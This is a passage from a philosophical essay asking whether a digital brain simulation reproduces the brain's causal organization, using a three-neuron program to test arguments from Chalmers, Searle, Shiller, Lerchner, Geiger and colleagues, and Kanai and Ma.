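CerebroSim is the largest brain-scale simulation found as of late 2026. It ran on 11.2 million cores of the LineShine supercomputer, with an average of nearly 7,700 neurons per core. LineShine is still the world's fastest supercomputer, according to a November report, *China's LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks* (Ma, 2026). Feng and colleagues measure CerebroSim's speed as 24.44 quadrillion arithmetic operations per second, but give neither a time step nor a speed relative to real time. Lu and colleagues give both for a simulation with as many neurons and about half as many synapses. Their simulator ran more slowly when the neurons fired more often.

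| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Time step | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEST, patch of cortex | 77,000 | 300 million | 0.1 ms | 1.9 times faster than real time |
| Schöfmann and colleagues, same model | 77,000 | 300 million | 0.1 ms | 22.7 times faster than real time |
| Lu and colleagues, human brain scale | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 1 or 0.1 ms | 65 to 119 times slower than real time |
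| CerebroSim, human brain scale | 86 billion | 100 trillion | not reported | not reported |

Simulating neurons in more detail takes much more computation. Feng and colleagues cite a simulation of the mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, that runs on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It models some of the structure inside each neuron. GeekWire reported that it takes up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

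The human-scale simulations have the right number of neurons, but they aren't copies of anyone's brain. Feng and colleagues kept all the synapses at fixed strengths, so their model can't learn. Lu and colleagues based theirs on brain scans of the project's corresponding author, Jianfeng Feng. The scans gave estimates of how strongly small blocks of tissue connect, but not which neurons connect to which, so the researchers used a statistical model to generate the individual connections. The simulated scan signals had an average correlation of 0.93 with Feng's real ones at rest, but only after the researchers had fitted the model to those same signals. Many different patterns of connections between individual neurons could produce a similar match.

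## Do the register updates reproduce the causal pattern between neurons?

Even with a perfect map of someone's neural connections, a computer would store each neuron as a number, and a processor would update those numbers a few at a time. The second premise requires the numbers to affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons do. A simulation of three neurons is enough to examine whether they can.

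### Causation among the voltages

In chapter 9 of *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers points out that each memory location representing a neuron is physically a voltage in the machine. He holds that the causal patterns among the machine's circuits would be responsible for any experience it had. In his 2012 paper, he writes that in a computer "circuits and voltages push each other around", much as neurons do.

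Searle argued that a program is only syntax, meaning rules for handling symbols by their form, and that syntax is not enough for a mind. Chalmers replies that Searle confuses a program with the machine that runs it. A recipe is also only syntax, but the cake baked from it is crumbly.

This is a good answer to Searle's argument, but it shows only that the machine contains real causation. A computer working out a payroll also has voltages that affect one another. The second premise also requires the causation to follow the brain's pattern, so if neuron A excites neuron B, the voltage representing A must affect the voltage representing B. In an ordinary computer, it can do so only through the processor.

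### From a skull full of demons to one

Chalmers's argument that an indirect effect is enough begins with Searle's Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese follows a program's rules by hand, keeps records on slips of paper, and produces the replies of a Chinese speaker. Searle thinks it is obvious that nothing in the room understands Chinese. Chalmers calls the person a demon. He supposes that the program copies the brain of a Chinese speaker who is looking at a red apple, with one slip for each neuron, and he connects that brain to the room by a series of small changes:

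1. Tiny demons replace the neurons one at a time. Each demon receives signals from its neighbours, calculates what the neuron would have done, and signals its neighbours in turn.
2. One demon takes over the work of two neighbouring demons. It keeps a slip of paper at each neuron's location and updates each slip according to the incoming signals and the state of the other slip.
3. The demons keep merging until only one is left, with billions of slips. It dashes around the skull, updating each slip according to the slips near it.

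At the end, one slip affects the demon, which then changes another slip. Chalmers says the slips are still causally related, and he calls the demon "a kind of causal facilitator". He thinks the demon's own consciousness is irrelevant, because a simple lookup table could do its job. If the demon memorized every slip, the relevant pattern would lie among billions of locations in its memory. That version is very close to a computer, with the processor in the demon's place, although Chalmers calls only the demon a causal facilitator.

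The fading and dancing qualia arguments apply to this series only if each change preserves the causal organization. Chalmers asserts that it does, but his story doesn't prove it. Merging two demons replaces two small parts with one larger part, and he agrees that replacing a whole brain with a single box might destroy the interactions inside it. But the slips stay separate when demons merge, so each neuron still has its own changing state. A critic can reply that the slips no longer interact in the right way, and that each merger loses a little of the brain's causal pattern.

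After the first merger, billions of demons signal one another exactly as before, and only the link between two neighbours has changed, because one demon now does the work of both. A critic who says this link no longer counts as causal must explain what the two demons had that the two slips lack.

### Parts that do nothing themselves

One candidate comes from the philosopher Derek Shiller. Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, assumes that consciousness depends on organization and asks what a system must be like to have an organization properly. He suggests that its parts need a certain integrity, and he lists several conditions that brains seem to meet and ordinary computers don't. Four of them are especially relevant to a simulated brain:

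| Condition | Neurons | Stored numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A part is active in producing its own changes | Neurons stimulate one another by releasing transmitters | Numbers wait for a processor to load, alter and store them |
| A part keeps the same material over time | The same cells last for years, and their matter changes gradually | A number's location may change, even during one run |
| A part's state has a simple physical basis | Scans show roughly which circuits are active | Finding out what a number stands for means tracing pointers and instructions |
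| The system tolerates small faults | One extra spike usually makes little difference | One wrong bit in an instruction can ruin the whole run |

The first condition, which Shiller calls causal integration, is the most direct challenge to Chalmers. Shiller writes that the stored data "do nothing themselves". He has artificial neural networks in mind, but brain simulations store their neurons in the same way.

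That isn't quite true of the hardware. When the processor loads B's cell, the voltage in the cell determines what the register receives. If the cell holds a 1, neuron A comes on at the next step. So the cell does affect A, but only when an instruction selects it. Shiller's stronger point is that in a brain, each receiving neuron combines its own inputs, whereas in the computer the same few circuits do this for every neuron.

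Chalmers has some sympathy for a condition of this kind. In a speculative chapter of *The Conscious Mind*, he wonders whether only "active" causal relations might give rise to experience. He is concerned there with very simple systems such as thermostats, and he adds that there may be no fundamental distinction between active and passive causation.

To support causal integration and continuity, Shiller imagines a "brain transducer". It takes in a frozen brain, works out what state that brain would have been in a moment later, and builds a new frozen brain in that state out of different atoms. Feeding each new brain back in would produce the whole series of states a conscious brain would go through. Shiller's intuition is that the series would not be conscious. He compares the transducer to a program that reads old activation levels and writes new ones elsewhere in memory.

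Many people would probably share this intuition, but it is hard to tell whether it comes from the brains being frozen, their matter always being new, or an outside machine doing all the work. Shiller says he has found it hard to isolate single conditions in thought experiments, and he considers the case for each one "somewhat weak" if it rests on integrity alone. He claims only that the transducer's brains would plausibly not be conscious even if functionalism is true.

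Of the two conditions, continuity seems to provide the weaker objection to simulation in general. The three-neuron program keeps A in one memory cell if it copies its new values back, but not if it swaps buffers. It would be surprising if a programmer's choice between these methods decided whether a simulated brain was conscious. In any case, Shiller points out that engineers could reserve a fixed piece of memory for each value.

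### One circuit for every part

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, distinguish the algorithm a system runs from the way its physical components constrain one another. The same algorithm can run on hardware with many different causal structures. Their main example is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, running on graphics processors. The parts of the algorithm may depend on one another in dense patterns. But the transistors that carry out one part don't act back on those that carry out another, because a control system activates them in sequence and moves data between memory and processing units. Chandaria and colleagues conclude that the hardware's causal structure is "fundamentally different from the causal structure of the algorithm it implements".

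This passage isn't about brain simulations, but its description fits the three-neuron program. A and B affect each other in the network, but in the computer neither neuron has a circuit of its own apart from its memory cells, so no circuit belonging to A is in mutual contact with one belonging to B.

Chandaria and colleagues don't claim that this settles whether such a machine could be conscious, but it would matter a great deal under theories that tie consciousness to physical causal structure, such as integrated information theory, their main example. They also ask whether a coarser description of ordinary hardware could reveal the missing integration. The signs they would look for include a change to one subsystem spreading widely through the others, and the activity of the whole collapsing when an important link is cut.

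The three-neuron program shows both signs if one looks only at the values stored after each step. Starting from (1,0,0), changing C to 1 eventually turns all three neurons on for good. If a programmer instead makes A's update load a constant 0 in place of B, all activity stops after two steps. The corresponding changes to the network have the same effects. A computer can therefore have the network's pattern at one level of description and a different pattern at another. To show that it really has both, one needs a definition of when a coarse causal pattern is present in a finer one.

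### A test by intervention

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) provide such a definition. They aim to make precise Chalmers's requirement that a system's causal structure mirror a computation. They mostly discuss artificial neural networks, but their definitions apply just as well to a program that simulates real neurons.

A causal model M consists of a set of variables V and, for each variable X, a mechanism F_X, which is a rule that gives X's value from the values of other variables. The three-neuron network contains loops, but treating each neuron at each step as a separate variable removes them. If A₀ is neuron A at the start and A₁ is the same neuron one step later, then A₁ = B₀ OR C₀. Run(M) denotes the values that all the variables take when the mechanisms operate.

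An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value. For example, it can set C₀ to 1 whatever C₀ would otherwise have been. M_i is the model after intervention i.

Now take a detailed model L, such as a model of the computer, and a coarser model H, such as the network. An exact transformation from L to H consists of two maps. The map τ translates values of L's variables into values of H's variables, and the map ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. They must satisfy

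τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. In other words, there are two ways to find out what an intervention does. One can change the computer, let it run and translate the result, or one can translate the change, apply it to the network and let the network run. The two results must agree.

A constructive abstraction is an exact transformation in which each variable in H has its own set of variables in L. These sets don't overlap, and each set has a rule that converts its variables' values into a value of the variable in H. These rules determine τ and ω. Some variables in L may belong to no set. In one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, four of a neural network's thirteen variables have no counterpart in the coarser model.

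### The three-neuron program under intervention

For this test, every memory cell and register counts as a separate variable at each instruction. The program is the version that copies its new values back into cells 10, 11 and 12. Neuron A at step t corresponds to the content of cell 10 at the start of that step, and B and C correspond to cells 11 and 12 in the same way. The registers, cells 20–22 and everything that happens partway through a step have no counterpart in the network.

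Suppose the state is (1,0,0) and someone puts a 1 in cell 12 before the next step. The cells now hold (1,0,1). After one step they hold (1,1,0), and after two they hold (1,1,1). Setting C to 1 in the network gives the same two states. The results agree for all eight possible states and for any change made between steps, because the program loads whatever the three cells contain and applies the network's rules to it. The network is therefore a constructive abstraction of the program.

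The same test can work for a larger simulator, but the state between steps has to include more than the neurons' states. In NEST, for example, it would also include the slots that hold input for future time steps, because their totals represent spikes that have been sent but have not yet arrived.

Within a step, the agreement breaks down. The program computes A's new value in instructions 1–4, B's in instructions 5 and 6, and C's in instructions 7–10. Start from (1,1,0) and compare three cases:

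| Change to cell 10 | State after the step |
|---|---|
| None | (1,1,1) |
| Set to 0 before the step | (1,0,0) |
| Set to 0 after instruction 6 | (1,1,0) |

A can only be 1 or 0 before the step, and neither value leads to (1,1,0). The late change produces this state because B's update uses A's old value and C's uses the altered one. In the network, A has a single value at each step, and B and C both respond to it.

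This doesn't violate the definition of a constructive abstraction, because ω doesn't have to cover changes to cell 10 halfway through a step. But someone could make such a change, so the computer has causal structure that the network model leaves out. One can still describe the effect in the network's terms, since setting cell 10 to 0 after instruction 6 has the same result as setting C to 0 after the step. Setting cell 10 to 1 at that point makes C's new value equal B's old value, whatever A was, which amounts to changing C's rule rather than setting its value.

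The fine structure also depends on details of the program unrelated to the neurons. If the program computed the neurons in the order C, B, A, and someone set cell 10 to 0 after C's update, the result would be (1,0,1). If it instead kept A's value in a register after updating B, and used that copy for C, the late change would have no effect. All three programs simulate the same network correctly when nobody interferes.

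### Real neurons fail the same test

Three real neurons would depart from the network model in the same way as the computer, so this departure doesn't show that the computer only appears to have the network's causal pattern. A's axon, the fibre that carries its spikes, would branch to reach both B and C. Suppose the state is (1,1,0) and someone blocks the branch to C for one step. A's signal still turns B on but doesn't reach C, which stays off. B's signal keeps A on, so the next state is (1,1,0), which no setting of A could have produced.

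The network model has no variables for the branches of an axon, just as it has none for the computer's instructions. Any coarse model will fail to represent some changes to the finer details. The network model's failure to represent changes within a step therefore can't show that the computer lacks the neurons' pattern, unless the same kind of failure shows that the neurons lack it too.

The match also extends to the links between neurons. The network has five links, and the program has five load instructions, one for each link. The value that instruction 7 puts in a register corresponds to the signal from A to C, and setting it to 0 has the same effect as blocking that branch of the axon. Changing cell 10 just before instruction 7 runs does this indirectly. So the late change does have a counterpart in the network if the network model includes a variable for each link.

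Some differences remain at this finer level. In a circuit of real neurons, all five signals could travel at once, whereas the processor loads them in a fixed order. The computer's causal links also depend on the addresses in the program's instructions, which have no obvious parallel in the neurons.

The signals may also pass through the same register, but they do so at different times. Forcing the register to 0 for a single instruction therefore affects one link, and only a lasting fault affects them all. The model accordingly counts the register as a separate variable at each instruction. But this obscures the fact that one physical component does what five separate connections would do in the circuit of neurons.

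### Synapses are intermediaries too

Most neurons also affect each other through an intermediary. When a spike reaches the end of an axon, the cell releases a transmitter, which crosses a narrow gap and binds to receptors on the next cell. Shiller calls this influence direct in the sense that no outside mechanism has to manage it. Mediation alone therefore doesn't show that the computer lacks the brain's causal pattern, since by that standard most neurons wouldn't affect each other either. Chalmers explicitly allows replacing the links between parts if the pattern of dependence stays the same.

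However, a synapse typically connects a particular pair of cells, whereas a processor serves every pair. This difference seems more serious, but sharing a link doesn't have to change who affects whom. A digital telephone exchange can send many calls along one line by giving each call brief time slots, and each caller still affects only the person at the other end. If the line breaks, every call on it is cut off, but a drug that blocks a common type of receptor can also disable connections all over a brain.

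The comparison with a telephone line is limited because the line only carries signals, while the processor also computes how every neuron responds to them. The closest biological equivalent would be a brain whose neurons only stored their states, while a single cell visited each one and updated its state. Most people would hesitate to say that such a brain was organized like an ordinary one, even if its neurons fired at the same times as an ordinary brain's.

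A defender of the simulation could count the processor as part of whichever neuron it is updating. Neuron A would then consist of cell 10 together with the processor during instructions 1–4, and it would respond to its own inputs. Each part would have the causal powers that Shiller wants, but the parts would have to take turns using the same processor. Chalmers doesn't need to count the processor this way, because memory cells can meet his definition of implementation without doing the updating themselves.

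All physical causation might also have an intermediary. Chalmers, discussing what physics leaves open about the world, mentions Leckey's suggestion that a computational process might underlie all of space and time, with a separate register for each fundamental feature. If the registers were related in the right way, nobody inside that world could tell. Neurons there would affect each other only through register updates. It would be odd to say that they therefore had no causal organization, since everything physics tells us about them would still be true. This case is speculative, and a critic might answer that the people in such a world would not be conscious. But the critic would then have to explain how we know that our own neurons aren't like theirs.

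### Which pattern does the principle require?

Under Chalmers's criterion, the simulation must have the causal pattern among neurons at a level fine enough to determine behaviour. The three-neuron program has the corresponding pattern between steps, and much of it within steps. Chalmers can't require the hardware to match at every finer level, because a silicon chip that replaces a neuron would fail that test too, since its internal processes are nothing like the cell's.

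Therefore, even if Chandaria and colleagues are right that the hardware has a fundamentally different structure, this does not refute the second premise. Harnad is right that a simulation has the causal structure of a machine executing an algorithm, but it can also have the coarser structure, so his objection does not refute the premise either.

This makes the second premise easier to defend but the first harder. The replacement arguments were about chips that each do their own work and signal each other through their own connections. They would equally support a stricter principle, that experience depends on causal organization among parts that each have their own machinery. On that principle, a brain of separate chips would be conscious, but a single processor might not be. Someone who uses separate chips to argue for invariance, and then applies it to a processor that has only the looser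 pattern, has changed the meaning of "causal organization".

The merging demons are the only part of Chalmers's case that bridges this gap. Suppose the stricter principle is true and experience fades as the demons merge. Every subject in the series behaves normally. If these subjects also keep making normal judgements, some will be as badly wrong about their own experience as Joe was at the basketball game, and anyone who found Joe's case implausible should find theirs implausible too.

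A critic can avoid this by saying that the judgements fade along with the experience, so that there is less and less of a person to be mistaken. Chalmers allows that a lookup table could behave like a person and have no mind, so this reply is not absurd. But a lookup table has lost the interactions between neurons, whereas the slips of paper still change as the neurons would, including when someone alters one of them. The critic has to hold that people gradually stop having beliefs because fewer workers are doing the same calculations. That is hard for a functionalist about belief to accept, and Shiller's tentative case for causal integration is probably not strong enough to justify it. It is easier to accept for someone who already thinks that a mind depends on what its physical parts do on their own.

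Even if the critic is right, the objection applies only to some kinds of computer, not to silicon in general. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) classify some objections as challenges to computational functionalism that leave digital consciousness possible. The shared-processor objection belongs in that category because engineers could give every simulated neuron its own circuit. Chandaria and colleagues think that neuromorphic chips, whose artificial neurons spike only in response to their neighbours' signals, are more likely to have the physical integration that ordinary processors lack. On the stricter principle, the same brain model could be conscious on one of these chips and not on an ordinary computer, even if it produced the same spikes on both.

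## Is the match in the machine or only in an interpretation?

The three-neuron program has the network's causal pattern only if memory cell 10 counts as neuron A, cell 11 as B and cell 12 as C. A programmer chose this pairing, and someone else could read the same cells differently. Some critics conclude that the pattern exists only for people who interpret the machine. They tend to run together three things that might be up to us:

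- what a stored number stands for, such as a neuron or a lamp
- which voltages count as 0 and which count as 1
- which physical parts and states belong together as "neuron A"

Grouping physical states is a problem for the principle only if any grouping is allowed. If nothing about the computer favoured cell 10 over an arbitrary collection of physical states, the computer would have the brain's topology only relative to a grouping, and so would a bucket of water. That would damage the principle, because whether someone has a headache can't depend on how an observer groups things.

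### Meanings and voltages

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, describe a chess program that could also control a strip of coloured lights in an art installation, with each lamp's colour depending on a chess piece. They conclude that there is no fact about what the program is doing apart from the human practices around it. That may be true if "doing" means playing chess. But the voltages affect one another in the same way in both uses, and Chalmers's account of implementation depends only on how physical states affect one another, so it allows people to give the program's numbers any meaning they like.

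Bishop and Nasuto's other example is a circuit with two inputs. Its output is 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means "true", the circuit computes "and". If 0 volts means "true", the same circuit computes "or", because its output is then true whenever at least one input is.

Swapping the labels has a similar effect on the three-neuron program. The original rules were A′ = B or C, B′ = A, and C′ = A and B. If every 0 becomes a 1 and every 1 becomes a 0, the rules become:

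- A′ = B and C
- B′ = A
- C′ = A or B

"And" and "or" have swapped places, but A still depends on B and C, B on A, and C on A and B. Each physical state also still leads to the same next state. In Chalmers's recipe, the names of the states don't matter, so the two sets of rules describe the same causal topology, and there is no need to decide which set the computer is really following.

An observer has less freedom in choosing the boundary between high and low voltages than in choosing what to call them. Suppose that a circuit treats anything above 3 volts as high and anything below 2 volts as low. If an observer puts the boundary at 5 volts, a cell at 4.8 volts counts as 0 and a cell at 5.1 volts counts as 1, although the circuit responds to both in the same way. The observer's labels then no longer predict how the circuit will respond. Ma and Kanai (2026) make this point about a transistor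 in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, writing that "the labelling does not make the gate switch," even though engineers decide what to call its voltages.

### Searle on syntax

*Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (Endicott, 1996) separates two of Searle's claims. The earlier one, from the Chinese room argument, is that a machine's symbols don't determine what they mean. The later one is that a machine's physical states don't even make anything in it a symbol. Searle stated this later claim in The New York Review of Books as "syntax is not intrinsic to physics."

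On the philosopher John Preston's reading, Searle argues that computation is relative to an observer because syntax defines computation and is itself relative to an observer. Preston quotes Searle as saying that a tighter definition of computation would be no help, because "syntax is essentially an observer-relative notion". Stricter rules for mappings would rule out the claim that a wall implements a word processor, but they wouldn't affect this argument.

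Chalmers can avoid Searle's objection by giving up the word "syntax". A combinatorial-state automaton doesn't need its states to be symbols, so Searle could be right that nothing is a symbol until someone uses it as one, and the computer could still have the brain's causal topology. Searle needs an argument that the division into parts and states is also relative to an observer. In the same exchange he said that nobody had given a clear meaning to the question of whether brains are "intrinsically" digital computers, but allowed that somebody might.

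### Lerchner's mapmaker

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) that the division of a physical system into computational states is relative to an observer. Physical quantities such as voltage vary continuously, but computation uses a finite set of states, so something has to "alphabetize" the physics, or divide it into symbols. Lerchner says that only an active, experiencing agent, which he calls a mapmaker, can do this. He concludes that computation presupposes experience and so can't produce it.

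Ma and Kanai report his example of a single varying voltage that one could read as Beethoven's Fifth, as the same music backwards and inverted, or as stock-market prices. Nothing in the voltage favours any of these readings.

Lerchner also distinguishes simulation from instantiation. A symbol's vehicle is the physical thing that carries it, and its content is what it means. He says that "vehicle causality" drives a simulation, whereas instantiating experience requires "content causality" and the right physical constitution. He denies that his argument favours biology, because he thinks an artificial system could be conscious because of its physical constitution, though never because of its program.

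The voltage example shows that we assign the meanings, which Chalmers can accept. He can also accept that only the vehicles cause anything in a computer, because causal topology is a pattern among vehicles. Lerchner's argument threatens his view only if the vehicles have no distinct states until a mapmaker divides them.

Digital circuits seem to be a counterexample. Engineers build each logic circuit to pull its output close to one of two voltage levels, so a signal that has weakened to 4.6 volts comes out near 5. Designers gave the circuit its two stable voltage ranges, just as a locksmith gives a lock its two positions, but neither device needs an observer to keep them.

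Bishop and Nasuto defend Lerchner against replies of this kind. They grant that a good computational description must follow a mechanism's real causal structure. But they say that someone must still choose the mechanism's boundaries, its states, and which physical changes count as steps of the computation, and that the physical facts don't settle these choices. They add that two different devices can share a computation only if both belong to some abstract type, and that a mapmaker must identify which devices belong to it.

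Identifying the members of a type requires an observer, but things can belong to the type without one. Planets followed elliptical orbits, which are an abstract type, before there were astronomers. Ma and Kanai similarly reply that an observer describes a causal structure without creating it. They compare this to describing a heart as a pump, a gland or an electrical oscillator, which doesn't create any of those features.

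Bishop and Nasuto also concede, in a footnote, that the number of computations one can consistently assign to a system falls as the system gets more complex. They maintain that the assignment always depends partly on a choice, but their example is the choice of which voltage counts as true, which does not change the topology.

By their own criterion, a system instantiates a process only if the same physical process occurs in it, so only real movements of air and water instantiate a storm. They think consciousness depends on metabolism in this way. Someone who accepts their view should reject Chalmers's first premise, whatever causal pattern the computer has.

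### Must the network be the only description?

Fekete and Edelman (2012), in *The (lack of) mental life of some machines*, argue that a formal structure must fit a physical system well and that the system itself must determine the fit, because a machine's mental life can't depend on an outside observer. They examine a digital computer that simulates a network of neurons and conclude that the fit is at best partial. In their view, a machine could be conscious only if it were an open, analogue system that changes continuously in time.

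The strictest way to meet their demand would be to require that the simulated network be the computer's only description, or its most fundamental one. An ordinary computer would fail because one can also describe it as a processor that executes instructions, and that description covers things the network leaves out. But a brain would fail too, because one can also describe it as molecules or particles, which are more fundamental than neurons. A rule that excludes the computer for having a lower level of description would leave neural organization with no role in anyone's experience.

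Their point about partial correspondence has the same difficulty, because real neurons also match a network model only partly.

These objections don't rule out a more modest demand. A system may have many descriptions, as long as facts about the system determine which are correct. Searle, Lerchner, and Fekete and Edelman can all ask Chalmers to say what those facts are.

### Kanai and Ma's intrinsic partitions

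Kanai and Ma answer with intrinsic computational functionalism, the view that if consciousness is computational, it depends on structures that a system has whether or not anyone interprets it. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* sets out the general position, and their paper on simulated consciousness gives the formal definitions.

Kanai and Ma distinguish implementing a computation from intrinsically realizing it. A system implements a computation if some mapping of its states gives the right transitions for all the relevant inputs and disturbances. It realizes the computation if, in addition, the groups of physical states in the mapping are real distinctions within the system, which affect how it behaves. A rule that sorts physical states into groups is a partition, and they call a partition intrinsic if it meets five conditions:

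1. Physical processes inside the system bring about the changes from one group to another.
2. Interventions on the system change these transitions in a systematic, lawful way.
3. The structure stays the same if someone merely renames the variables.
4. What makes something a state is its causal role, and no meaning that an observer gives it.
5. The current group, together with any input and intervention, determines the next group.

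One can test the last condition, called dynamical closure, on the three-neuron program. Suppose an observer groups its states by how many neurons are on. The states (1,1,0), (1,0,1) and (0,1,1) each have two neurons on, but they lead to states with three, two and one on, respectively. Having two neurons on therefore doesn't determine how many will be on at the next step, so this partition isn't intrinsic. Grouping the machine's states by the contents of cells 10, 11 and 12 at the start of each step meets the condition, because those three values determine the next three.

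The closure condition can't exclude every strange partition. The scale that seems to test for prime numbers meets the conditions on closure and interventions, so only the condition about causal role counts against grouping the prime positions together. That condition is the least precise of the five, yet in difficult cases we have to rely mainly on it.

The definition of realization then compares two systems, such as a brain B and a machine M. Each needs an intrinsic partition, and there must be one-to-one maps between their states, inputs, interventions and readouts (the parts of a system that one can observe together). If Δ gives the next state and h translates the brain's states into the machine's, then

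h(Δ_B(s)) = Δ_M(h(s))

for every relevant state s, under every matching pair of inputs and interventions. As in the test for causal abstraction, translating before or after the step must give the same answer. The readouts must match in the same way. The machine must also include a counterpart of anything in the body or environment that belongs to the structure in question.

### Registers, an unrolled circuit and a table

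Kanai and Ma illustrate the definition with a system of two binary variables, x and y, and a binary input u:

- x′ = y
- y′ = x XOR u

XOR, or "exclusive or", is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The system's output is x. If the system starts at (0,0) and receives the input 1, it moves to (0,1). If the input then stays at 0, the system alternates between (1,0) and (0,1). Three devices in the example produce the same outputs.

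One device has separate registers for x, y and the input. Setting the register for y changes everything that follows, just as setting y does in the original system, so the device realizes that system. Kanai and Ma say that clock-controlled memory cells can serve as these registers, so they don't regard clocked updating as an obstacle in itself.

The unrolled circuit has two parts for the starting state, x₀ and y₀, and a new pair for each step after it, so a run of 1,000 steps needs 2,002 parts. Each part takes a value once and keeps it. In the first device, jamming one register holds y at 1 for the whole run. Doing the same in the circuit would require fixing y₀, y₁ and all the rest separately, because no single part plays the role of y throughout. Kanai and Ma conclude that the interventions on the two devices don't match one to one, so the circuit doesn't realize the original system. They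 leave open whether having a lasting part matters to consciousness.

The table stores an output for every possible history of inputs. Covering all histories of up to 100 inputs takes about 2.5 × 10^30 entries. Nothing in the table corresponds to setting x to 1 halfway through a run. Someone could reorganize it to store and update x, but it would then be a different sort of mechanism.

### Why the theorem is conditional

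Kanai and Ma prove that if a machine realizes a brain's organization in this sense, it has the same consciousness-relevant properties as the brain. The proof assumes that these properties depend only on intrinsic organization, which is Chalmers's first premise with a stricter account of organization. The requirement that the machine realize the brain's organization is a stricter version of his second premise. The theorem supports neither premise, and Kanai and Ma acknowledge that all the substance is in the assumption and the definition.

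The formal results cover only systems that are deterministic, have finitely many states and advance in steps, whereas a brain is noisy and continuous. A system can also have several intrinsic partitions at different grains, and the theorem applies only once someone has fixed the grain. Kanai and Ma say that whether an ordinary computer could realize a brain's organization depends on how the computer's hardware and software are organized.

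The definition is still useful because anyone who says the match exists only in an interpretation now has to name a condition that the simulation fails to meet.

### Cells that change roles

The unrolled circuit raises a problem for ordinary programs, which often move data around. Suppose the three-neuron program moves every neuron's value along by one memory cell at each step. Cell 13 holds an offset of 0, 1 or 2, which the program uses to find each value. Neuron A is in cell 10 when the offset is 0, in cell 11 when it is 1 and in cell 12 when it is 2. B and C follow in order, wrapping round from cell 12 to cell 10.

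| Step | Network (A,B,C) | Cells 10–12 | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1,0,0) | (1,0,0) | 0 |
| 1 | (0,1,0) | (0,0,1) | 1 |
| 2 | (1,0,0) | (0,0,1) | 2 |
| 3 | (0,1,0) | (0,1,0) | 0 |

Between steps 1 and 2, the network's state changes while the contents of cells 10–12 stay the same. Holding cell 10 at 0 turns off A at one step, C at the next and B at the one after. No cell corresponds to neuron A for the whole run, so if realization requires a lasting piece of hardware for each variable, neither this program nor the unrolled circuit realizes the network.

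Kanai and Ma suggest a way to avoid this result. Discussing integrated information theory, a rival theory of consciousness, they say that a unit of a system need not be one physical element and might combine several. "The content of the cell that the offset selects" could then be a unit. There is good reason to accept this unit, because the program itself uses the offset to find A's value. If the programmer instead wrote out the loop three times with different addresses, the processor's record of which instruction comes next would select the cell. The unrolled circuit, by contrast, has no part that keeps track of which pair is current.

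Geiger and colleagues' full theory handles the moving cells more formally. It allows one to translate a system's variables into new ones before grouping them, provided the translation is one-to-one. Cells 10–12 have eight possible contents and the offset has three values, which makes 24 states. Each state corresponds to exactly one of the 24 combinations of a network state and an offset. After the translation, A, B and C are separate variables that follow the network's rules.

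### When the mapping does the work

Geiger and colleagues had a practical reason for allowing translations. They trained a neural network to decide whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, "same" or "different". The obvious method is to compare the objects in each pair and then compare the two results. They found no groups of artificial neurons that corresponded directly to the intermediate results. But they did find the method's causal structure when they rotated the space of possible activity in a layer, so that each new variable was a weighted mixture of the original neurons' activities.

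More complicated translations can create a match too easily. As Geiger and colleagues report, Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if any translation is allowed, a neural network implements every algorithm for its task. The theorem assumes that the network gives the right answers, is large enough for the algorithm to fit, and has layers that transform their inputs in a roughly one-to-one way. Such layers lose no information about the input, so a sufficiently complicated translation can compute from any layer what the algorithm's intermediate results would be. The device with a record of its inputs posed a similar problem for Chalmers's account of simpler automata.

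The translations in the proof are very contrived. Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding them in experiments, despite knowing that they existed. Geiger and colleagues are still willing to call the result implementation, because in principle such a translation lets someone control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts. They add that not every true claim of implementation explains much, and that a translation's suitability depends partly on what one wants to explain.

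That is a sensible policy for explaining behaviour, but Chalmers can't adopt it for experience. If experience depended on implementation in this permissive sense, a network could have the experiences that go with every algorithm for its task. If it depended on which translations suited our purposes, Searle would be right that the match depends on an observer. This is the most serious form of the charge that the match is only an interpretation, and answering it requires a limit on translations that doesn't depend on anyone's interests.

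An example from Geiger and colleagues suggests one limit. A circuit for the task with the two pairs has a part D₁ that registers whether the first pair match, and a part D₂ that calculates the final answer directly from all four objects. D₁ affects nothing. With a suitable translation, this circuit implements the obvious method, in which the result for the first pair does affect the answer. But under that translation, setting the first result to "same" means both fixing D₁ and rewiring D₂ to respond only to the second pair, so the translation supplies a causal link that the circuit lacks. One could therefore require that every change to a simulated neuron correspond to a change in the machine's physical state that leaves its wiring and program alone. The program with moving cells meets this requirement.

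The limit is not enough by itself, because a contrived code might still need only changes of state. A further test is whether the same mapping would work if the machine simulated a different network. A rule for following an offset would pass this test, but the scale's list of primes would fail because it is useless for any other task. A mapping would also fail if it used the network's own rules to calculate the current state from a clock and a record of the starting state, because it would contain the rules that the machine is supposed to follow.

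A mapping could get around this test by reading a program from an idle disk and running it. But the calculation it requires would then grow with every simulated step, and setting a neuron's state halfway through the run wouldn't correspond to any change on the disk at that moment. These tests aren't a complete definition, but they depend on the machine and the mapping, not on anyone's purposes.

### Encrypted memory

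Encryption is a good test because it makes a mapping extremely hard to find without necessarily making the mapping perform the computation. The mildest kind flips the contents of certain cells according to a secret key. If the key flips cells 10 and 12, the network state (1,0,0) appears in memory as (0,0,1). This only renames the states of individual cells and leaves the causal topology unchanged.

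A code can also combine the states of several neurons in one cell. Suppose that the three cells hold A XOR B, B XOR C, and C. Flipping only the last cell changes all three neurons, and changing only C requires flipping the last two cells. A and B no longer have regions of their own, so the memory fails Chalmers's original definition, but a simple one-to-one translation recovers the network.

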